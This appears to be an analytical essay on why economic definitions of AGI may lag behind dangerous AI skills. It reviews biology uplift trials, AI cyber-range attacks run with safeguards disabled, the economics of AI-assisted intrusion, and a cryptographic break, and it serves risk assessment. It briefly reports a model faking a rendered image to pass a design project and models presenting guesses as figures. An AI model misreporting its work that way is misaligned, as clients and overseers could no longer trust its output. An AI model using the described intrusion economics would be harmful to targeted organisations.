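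Anthropic has compared its models with people on a biological design problem done entirely on a computer. The company Dyno Therapeutics had already given the problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Participants receive measurements for a set of biological sequences without being told what the measurements mean. They must predict the results for other sequences and design new ones that score highly. The people had two to three hours, and the models had two. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three quarters of the people on design and nine tenths on prediction. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in the job market, but regards the test as only an early indicator of the ability to design new biology.

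Dyno grades job candidates and AI models in the same way, which allows a rare direct comparison of pay and capability. An AI that matches very well-paid specialists on their hiring test has clearly mastered a skill employers value, but a person who can't reliably grow cells would have little use for that skill.

### People who already know some biology

People with training may be a greater worry than novices, because they can ask better questions, notice bad advice and do the manual work themselves. There don't seem to be any published laboratory trials of how much AI helps trained people, so the evidence comes from written plans.

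In April 2026, Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists wrote a virology protocol. Those using the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.5 for those using an older Claude model and 11.6 for those with only the internet. A protocol with four critical errors would still fail unless somebody found and fixed them.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked biology experts to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The experts rated most of the scenarios as largely feasible, whereas similar plans by Anthropic's science fellows were only marginally feasible. The model tended to be too optimistic and sometimes presented guesses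 as figures. Users caught more of these errors if they knew how to challenge the model. The others carried the errors forward, a problem the novices in the laboratory trial also had.

In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI, and two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered said they couldn't have done the task without the model. AI replaced much of the specialist knowledge here, though the non-specialists already had doctorates in biology.

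Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a similar exercise with Anthropic's November model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that this small improvement probably didn't make the model dangerous in a new way, but isn't convinced that such tests would give advance warning of an improvement that did.

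Anthropic is less reassuring about people with more resources. It said that, without safeguards, the earlier Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

### Which part of the job to count

Even an exact wage weight for biologists would be a poor measure of the potential for misuse, because most of their paid work, such as teaching and testing new drugs, would be of no use to someone planning an attack. If 1% of the pay in the four biology occupations went to tasks that matter for misuse, those tasks would account for about $310 million a year, or 0.003% of American wages. An AI could learn to do them with almost no increase in its wage-weighted score, and it could do the other 99% of biologists' work, measured by pay, without being any more dangerous.

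Biologists' pay also depends on originality more than misuse does. A laboratory gains little by repeating a published experiment, so it pays senior biologists to find new questions and promising ideas. Someone who wants to cause harm might only need to repeat what others have done. This is why Anthropic assesses help with known weapons separately from help with new ones. It already takes precautions on the assumption that its recent models could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its reviewers found Mythos 5.1 very reliable at summarising the literature but weak at original ideas and strategic judgement, which are much of what a senior biologist is paid for. Those weaknesses would greatly lower the model's score on a measure based on biologists' pay, even if someone copying earlier work did not need originality or strategic judgement.

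The most useful help in a laboratory may not appear in anyone's job title. When a student's experiment fails, a colleague at the next bench often suggests what went wrong. Those few minutes of advice account for little of the colleague's pay, but they might determine whether someone working alone ever gets an experiment to work.

Davidson's measure counts only cognitive tasks, so it would include advice on which components to use but exclude the manual work that follows. An AI could therefore get the maximum score for biology and still leave a novice unable to finish an experiment. But if bad advice is the main obstacle, a small gain on the measure could greatly increase the number of novices who succeed. The wage weight is the same in both cases, so finding out whether advice or manual work is the main obstacle requires more trials in real laboratories, with current models and with people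 who already have some training.

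## Cyber offence: damage and cost that payrolls do not show

Cyber offence happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI can do most of it alone, whereas an AI that advises a novice biologist still depends on the novice to do the physical work.

An intruder usually breaks into an organisation by finding a weakness, using it to get in, and working through the network to reach something valuable, ideally before anyone notices. The weakness may be an unknown software flaw, but is often a known flaw that nobody has fixed or an exposed password. The intruder can then copy files, lock them for ransom or destroy them.

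Some organisations pay testers to do this legally so that they can fix the weaknesses the testers find. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, got deep into the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one of the two detected and contained the intrusion. This legal trade is small. Most other offensive work is done by states, whose hackers are not counted in the wage survey, and by criminals, who get much of their income from ransoms and stolen money instead of wages. Defence is a larger trade, but American information security analysts earn only 0.23% of all wages.

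### NotPetya

NotPetya was malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying a ransom, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Most analysts concluded that its purpose was to punish Ukraine.

The US and UK governments publicly blamed Russia for the attack in February 2018 (Meyer 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*). Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* attributes the software to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, whose hackers released it through the servers of a small Ukrainian software company. It then spread far beyond Ukraine, apparently by accident, and hit Russian companies too.

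The best-known estimate of NotPetya's damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed for WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). There seems to be no public explanation of how the White House reached this figure, but we can partly check it against company disclosures. An early count of reported losses came to $1.2 billion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative later reached a total of $4.9 billion, including $1 billion at the delivery company FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. It assumed that companies that published no figure had lost little, since large listed companies would probably have had to disclose a serious loss.

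That assumption is weaker for private firms, especially in Ukraine. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces the usual figure for Ukrainian losses, 0.5% of GDP or about $560 million, to a remark by the finance minister with no known method behind it.

A count of direct victims also leaves out their customers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption spread from the companies NotPetya hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, as we would expect when the elasticity of substitution is low. So $10 billion is plausible, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

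Nobody outside Russia's government seems to know how many people worked on NotPetya. If 500 people had worked on it for a full year at $200,000 each, which is probably far too many people, their pay would total $100 million, or 1% of the $10 billion in damage. With 50 people, it would be 0.1%. The same $10 billion would pay about 75,000 American security analysts for a year, roughly 40% of all those counted in the wage survey.

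### Tests of AI on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI's hacking ability since 2023. It measures this partly with time horizons, like METR's but for cybersecurity tasks and with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means they would grow almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the faster trend.

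A long attack needs many such tasks in a row, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first success, in April 2026. The range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model averaged 16.

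A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also became the first model to solve AISI's other range, which simulates industrial systems (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Earlier ranges contained deliberate routes for an attacker to find, but AISI put none in this one. It gave the models only the goal of taking control of the research systems.

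AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
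|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial) | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that rate would be a very large improvement on April, and the target was much harder this time.

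Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The average American security analyst earns $168 in under three hours.

### How Zero Energy differs from a real target

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally block requests like this. The network had automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems first, but a configuration mistake let them reach the internal ones directly.

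The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. A model that sets off alarms for 15 hours may be stopped before it finishes if somebody is watching. But one of the two organisations that CISA tested noticed nothing, so human defenders don't always make much difference.

Real networks can also be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had no staff to make mistakes and no forgotten old systems. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI also thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

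A separate test suggests that the hardest real targets were still out of reach in September. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite", so we shouldn't conclude from Zero Energy that GPT-6 Astra can break into every system.

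However, at these prices an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. If only one attempt in 100 worked against real companies, each success would cost an average of $16,800 in computing. If a gang had a model without safeguards and its 99 failures didn't get it caught, a $1 million ransom would still bring it a large profit, and almost none of its spending would be on wages.

### The HAWK signature scheme

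Attackers can also look for flaws in the mathematics that protects data, rather than in a particular network. For example, a digital signature scheme lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website. HAWK, a proposed scheme intended to stay secure even against quantum computers, was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

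*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 28 July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing at list prices. The one researcher who worked with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key falls from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size could restore HAWK's security, but it would make the scheme too inefficient to compete with others, so its designers withdrew it.

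$100,000 is less than an average security analyst earns in a year. But the comparison with two years of review overstates Claude's achievement, because the reviewers weren't working on HAWK full-time and had already done much of the work. Earlier researchers had proved that a kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack, and Claude found one. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He thinks finding the right direction is harder than the last step. A person reached similar results later the same week.

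*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer's blog Cryptography Engineering, agrees that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The blogger finds the attack more worrying for that reason, because AI is very good at applying known tools thoroughly, and people have never had time to do this for every scheme. The HAWK attack is therefore good evidence that AI can cheaply find what the best cryptographers have missed, but weak evidence that it can replace them.

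No one was using HAWK, so the attack did no damage. Anthropic told the designers in June, before it published. A similar flaw in a widely used scheme would be far more dangerous if an attacker had it, because one discovery could expose a very large number of organisations at once.

### From ability to catastrophe

Most cyberattacks do limited damage, even when states carry them out. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was among the most effective ever against an energy system, yet it cut off power to 230,000 people for only six hours. The Loop puts the total cost of large-scale cyber catastrophes at $310 billion over 25 years, with about 93% of it before 2008. NotPetya accounts for more than half of the remainder, which is under $22 billion. The estimates for the early years are probably rough, but the figures contain no sign that such events get worse as people rely more on computers.

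NotPetya also did far less damage than a pandemic can. Cutler and Summers's estimate of what COVID-19 cost the US is 1,600 times the cost of NotPetya. A cyberattack could perhaps do that much damage by disabling electricity or payments across a whole country for weeks.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, about two to four times what all American security analysts together now earn in a year. It also argued that companies spend too little on security because others bear part of the cost of an attack.

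This record comes from a time when skilled attackers were scarce. If AI lets one group attack thousands of organisations at once, the people who normally restore systems may not keep up. But defenders can use the same AI, so the outcome also depends on how quickly they find and fix weaknesses.

Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes Drew Breunig's argument that security becomes a spending contest. If models keep finding flaws for as long as someone pays, defenders must spend more on finding them than attackers do. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each search has a 90% chance of finding any given flaw. If the developer searches once and repairs the flaws found, about ten remain, and an attacker who runs the same search will find about nine of them. If the developer searches and repairs three times, the attacker has about a 9% chance of finding anything.

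Defenders can afford this more easily than it might seem, because one repair to shared software can protect everyone who uses it. The calculation assumes each search is independent and nobody adds new code. If both sides use the same model, the attacker may miss the same flaws as the developer, which helps the defender, but an attacker with a better model would do better than 9%.

Users also have to install the patch. The NCSC finds that even state-linked attackers often exploit flaws for which the victim hasn't installed an existing patch.

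Its officials differ in emphasis on which side AI helps more. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argues that attackers benefit more for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises his reasons. Attackers can easily tell whether an attack worked, and a failed attempt may have few consequences. Defenders get no such clear signal and have to change live systems, where a mistake could cause the shutdown they are trying to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each change, which slows defenders down.

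In its annual review, however, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own their networks and can monitor and change them, though they will need investment and clear direction to benefit. Both views can be true if defenders need years to build that advantage and attackers can use AI today.

Safeguards can also hold defenders back. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that AI models had refused many requests from defenders. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, days after it delayed Astra because that model had reached "critical" hacking ability.

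### Repairs and real attacks in 2026

Software repairs increased first. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in one update. A British government pilot that used AI to search its own networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. These numbers show that developers were finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster, but they don't measure how quickly hospitals and power companies installed the fixes.

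In late September there was still no comparable rise in attacks, and at the start of November experts had not yet seen a rise in the exploitation of flaws. On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using AI frameworks built for lawful testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such framework was reportedly used in an October breach of the European Commission.

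The NCSC gave no number, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks may not mean a rise in total attacks, because criminals may be using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. Serious attacks were also increasing before the 2026 models existed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) reports 204 "nationally significant" incidents in Britain in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before.

None of the recent attacks used new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks basic security measures could have prevented nearly all of them. So far, criminals seem to be gaining mainly from speed and low cost, not from the kind of original research that GPT-6 Astra did in Zero Energy. That could change if models with Astra's ability become available without safeguards. The current frameworks are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier.

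## Whether these skills arrive before broad economic competence

The argument against economic definitions depends on its third premise, that AI can acquire the skills of the three fields separately from those most paid work needs. The order in which AI acquires the two sets of skills matters as much as the gap between them.

Suppose a government plans to take precautions once AI can do half of all paid work. If AI learns hacking at about the same time as bookkeeping and teaching, the government acts at the right moment. If AI learns hacking later, the government acts too early, which costs money but is safe, and if AI learns hacking first, it acts too late. So someone defending an economic definition of AGI only has to show that AI is unlikely to master AI research, biology or cyber offence long before it masters most other work.

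Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, describe a continuum of automation between crashing waves, in which AI's abilities surge over a small set of tasks, and rising tides, in which they improve more steadily over a broad range. The defender of an economic definition needs automation to be close to a rising tide, or the waves to hit ordinary work first.

### The case for ordinary work first

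Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that AI will automate ordinary work first. Their Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, responds to AI company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who expect AI to change the world mainly by speeding up research.

Erdil and Barnett first estimate how much research has contributed to growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research and development (R&D) by private firms supplied about 0.2 percentage points of this. They attribute another 0.2 points to public research, which is smaller than private R&D but probably benefits outsiders more. Together, these account for about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, such as machinery and buildings, and much of the rest came from sources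 such as better management and learning on the job.

They also estimate that output would rise by about 6% if AI increased all labour by 10%, but by little more than 1% if it increased research by 10%. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they think is very unlikely, the gain from 10% more research would be only about 3%. Since a company captures only part of the benefit of its own research, it has more reason to buy AI for ordinary tasks.

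This is a reasonable way to predict where AI will create the most economic value. Erdil and Barnett's second argument matters more for a warning, because it is about the skills research requires.

They took the 14 tasks that O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists for medical scientists, who earn the most in total of the four biology occupations counted earlier. They judged that an AI could do only 6 of the 14 by abstract reasoning alone, including writing journal articles and grant applications but not preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials or directing a study. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. Weighting the tasks by O*NET's importance ratings lowers the share from 43% to 40%. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and concluded that much of research needs either a body or advanced computer skills.

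Research also requires people to run long projects and coordinate with colleagues. Erdil and Barnett think that by the time AI can do all this, it will already have automated a large share of more routine jobs. They therefore expect takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", meaning that it will affect much of the economy and most people will notice. They expect several waves of automation to displace many workers before AI transforms science or growth. If they are right, a wage-weighted score would be high well before AI could take over research, and the automation would be obvious without the score.

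The count of 6 in 14 applies to an AI that can only reason and can't use laboratory software or look at a slide. Current models can do some of both. Davidson's list of cognitive tasks would also include planning a study, which Erdil and Barnett exclude. They ask when AI could do *all* of a scientist's job, but someone who wants to make a pathogen may only need good advice. They also don't discuss hacking, which needs no laboratory.

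### How AI research differs from medical science

AI research is unusually easy to automate, even compared with other research jobs, partly because it needs little physical work. The experiments run on computers that other people have already installed.

AI research also tolerates failed attempts. Suppose only one in 50 of an agent's ideas for speeding up training works, and each idea costs $200 to test. The company pays $10,000 on average for an improvement that might save it millions. A surgeon needs a far higher success rate. The advantage shrinks if ideas can only be tested in large experiments, since 50 tests at $1 million each cost $50 million. The computing bottleneck discussed earlier could matter in such cases.

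Many results in these fields are quick to check. A test can soon show whether a program runs faster, whereas a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for years. Quick checks help in training AI because reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of attempts.

AI companies also have good reasons to start with their own staff's work. They know it better than any other job, they have years of code and experimental records to train models on, and they don't need a licence to automate it. Their researchers are also highly paid. If an AI costs $100 an hour to run, nobody will use it to replace a clerk on $20 an hour, but it could save money on a researcher who earns $287,180 a year, or about $138 an hour. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth what the most capable models cost.

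I think these replies refute the claim that AI research can be automated only after most other jobs, but they don't refute all of Erdil and Barnett's argument.

An AI that could fully replace a senior AI researcher would have to choose a good question, recognise when a surprising result is a mistake, and keep a project going for months. Such an AI could very likely also do a great deal of office work.

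However, an AI that can do a great deal of office work may still be unable to do "most" paid work. If half of all wages pay for work that needs a body, an AI that could do every desk job in the country, including AI research, would cover exactly 50% of wages and narrowly miss a threshold of more than half. AI can also speed up research, as it seems to be doing at Anthropic, long before it can replace a senior researcher.

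### One ability behind many scores

Defenders can also point to correlations between test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared part of their scores a general factor. AI models show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means either score can be predicted perfectly from the other.

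Later studies agree. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that a single component explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, but attributes this partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most relevant study because four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid work. Among 96 versions of recent models, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. The four economic benchmarks did not form a separate group by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. A simple average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in its economic scores, and a three-factor summary raised this slightly, to 81%. So a model's general ability is a good guide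 to how well it does on tests of office work.

None of the 12 benchmarks tests hacking or laboratory biology, so the study can't show that those skills follow the same factor. Much of the pattern may also come from models improving over time, since about half the variation in Zhu's general factor tracks release date. If companies improve hacking and bookkeeping every year through separate training, the two scores will be highly correlated across models of different ages, but the correlation will break down if companies stop working on one of them. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share fell to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be confident that it had really fallen. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) made a similar correction for model size, which by Zhu's account lowered the average correlation from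 0.64 to 0.48.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that two skills arrive together. Suppose a single number describes an AI's general ability, and it rises by 10 points a year. AI matches professional hackers at 100 points and can do most paid work at 130. The two abilities are perfectly correlated across models, but AI reaches a professional level in hacking three years before it can do most paid work. A government that knew this could lower its threshold to the share of paid work AI can do at 100 points, but it would have to test hacking directly to find that share.

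There is also direct evidence of uneven ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks Epoch AI's capabilities index down by field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small, and both models are strong in both fields. Tests of complete pieces of paid work have found much larger differences.

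### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. That averages about 25 hours and $580 per project. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. An AI passes if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

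| Date | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figure is for Fable 5 and comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives it as 16.1%. The November figure is for Fable 5.2 and comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

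Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. By July, agents had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI to criticise their drafts. A steady improvement in ability can also produce a sudden jump in a score like this, because one serious fault spoils a project. Suppose an AI must meet all 20 of a project's requirements. If it meets each with a probability of 83%, it completes 2.4% of projects. At 96%, it completes 44%.

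A similar jump could happen in the use of AI. Each attempt by Fable 5 had a budget of $150. At a success rate of 15.8%, an acceptable project cost up to $950 in computing, more than the average freelancer charged. At 41.3%, the maximum would fall to about $360. The client would still have to work out which projects were acceptable, which can be difficult. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. An automated judge estimated that GPT-5.5 succeeded at 17.9% of projects, almost three times the rate human judges found.

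The index isn't weighted by wages. It includes a lot of design, video and architecture work but no nursing, selling or teaching, so AI may do badly on it because of weak visual skills that many office jobs don't need. The Center for AI Safety also found that AI's success rate doesn't fall on projects that take people longer, whereas it does on the software tasks behind METR's time horizons. For example, current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

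GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In Anthropic's comparison, the same model succeeded at only about 21% of the freelance projects.

Unlike the imaginary System B, which can do only the work of the three fields, Astra can also do other work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models some of Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65% of the grading criteria on average. The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls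 the result of such progress "Jagged AGI", meaning expert ability at many computer tasks and important gaps in others.

### The three fields beside the economy

The right-hand column of this table shows why we can't compare the latest figures to see which field is ahead.

| Measure | Result in late 2026 | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Full marks on one cybersecurity test |
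| Virology questions with images | 58% | Every answer is correct |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | Agents finish every task they get without help |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Every project is as good as a professional's |
| US businesses that use AI | About 25% | Every business uses AI for something |
| Effect of data centre building on US GDP | 0.3% | Building data centres has doubled GDP |

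The 58% in virology is far above the experts' average of 22%, but the 41.3% on freelance projects means professionals still do better work most of the time. Neither number shows whether AI is good at the job without a comparison with people.

Kan and colleagues have come closest to a common test with GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement as well as finance, law and chip design. They deliberately didn't choose the fields by share of GDP, because they expect the most capable models to matter much more in a few fields than in others. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

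But these totals understate what the models can do, because safety filters block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues suspect that Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads in biology mainly because its rivals refuse more often. An underlying model can therefore have a dangerous skill that its public score doesn't show. When UK testers ran GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off, it took over their hardest simulated network in every run.

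Cyber offence is the clearest case of a skill arriving before broad economic competence. AI can now do cyber work that would challenge specialists, while it still fails at most freelance projects. This doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, who were writing about research, but the argument against economic definitions requires only one of the three skills to arrive early.

The evidence on AI research is mixed. AI progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled in speed while most American businesses weren't using AI at all. Erdil and Barnett's account would not suggest that order. They could fairly reply that doubling the speed of progress does not yet transform it, and that people still choose the research questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended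 ones. In their own test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. There is too little laboratory evidence to say either way about biology.

The lead in cyber offence may be short. The share of Remote Labor Index projects that AI completed successfully rose from about a sixth to about two fifths in four months, so AI might soon do most of them. A warning based on economic ability would then come perhaps a year or two late, rather than a decade. Even that delay could leave too little time to repair the software that hospitals and power companies depend on.

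### Why adoption is slower than ability

The two lowest figures in the table measure the use and effects of AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The survey counts a business as a user whether it has automated half its work or occasionally drafts an email with AI, so it doesn't show how much work AI does.

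In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small for such a large investment because most of the money goes on imports. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". GDP includes the construction of a data centre regardless of how well its models work, so the 0.3% is very weak evidence about what AI can do.

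Kapoor and colleagues offer an explanation for the slow effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to know whether testing could be made faster without becoming less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

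If they are right, growth and company profits may reveal dangerous ability very late, a problem the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has also raised about economic milestones. Slow adoption doesn't undermine a wage-weighted measure, because it counts what AI could do, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

But the delays don't affect everyone equally. A hospital has to consider patient privacy, staff training and existing contracts before it uses a new model. A criminal gang can start using it the same day, and an AI company can use a model in its own research before releasing it. So even if AI became equally good at everything at once, it could affect cyber offence and AI research well before it affected most paid work. Kapoor and colleagues call for a broad range of defences against the risks, and consider society's resilience to harm the most neglected of them. Resilience also depends on institutions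 that are slow to change, since a hospital that takes years to buy accounting software may take as long to replace its old computers.

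## Forecasts that use economic milestones

The definition of AGI can matter more than anything else in a forecast of when it will arrive. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast (the time within which they think it as likely as not to arrive). Adoption lags behind ability, so forecasters get different dates for what AI can do, what it would do to the economy if everyone used it, and what it has actually done to the economy.

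### Potential growth, actual growth and tasks

Cotra has defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast once people used it wherever it was profitable, according to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020). World output grows by about 3% a year, so growth would have to reach about 30% a year, which would double output every 2.6 years instead of every 23.

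The assumption about use means that software could meet Cotra's definition while growth was still 3%, if most companies hadn't adopted it yet. Slow adoption therefore doesn't delay the milestone, but official statistics don't measure potential growth.

Paul Christiano's test for slow takeoff uses actual growth in world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year. The table shows two imaginary economies in the four years before output doubles in a single year.

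| Growth in the four years | Output multiplies by | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 2.4 | Slow |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% | 1.8 | Fast |

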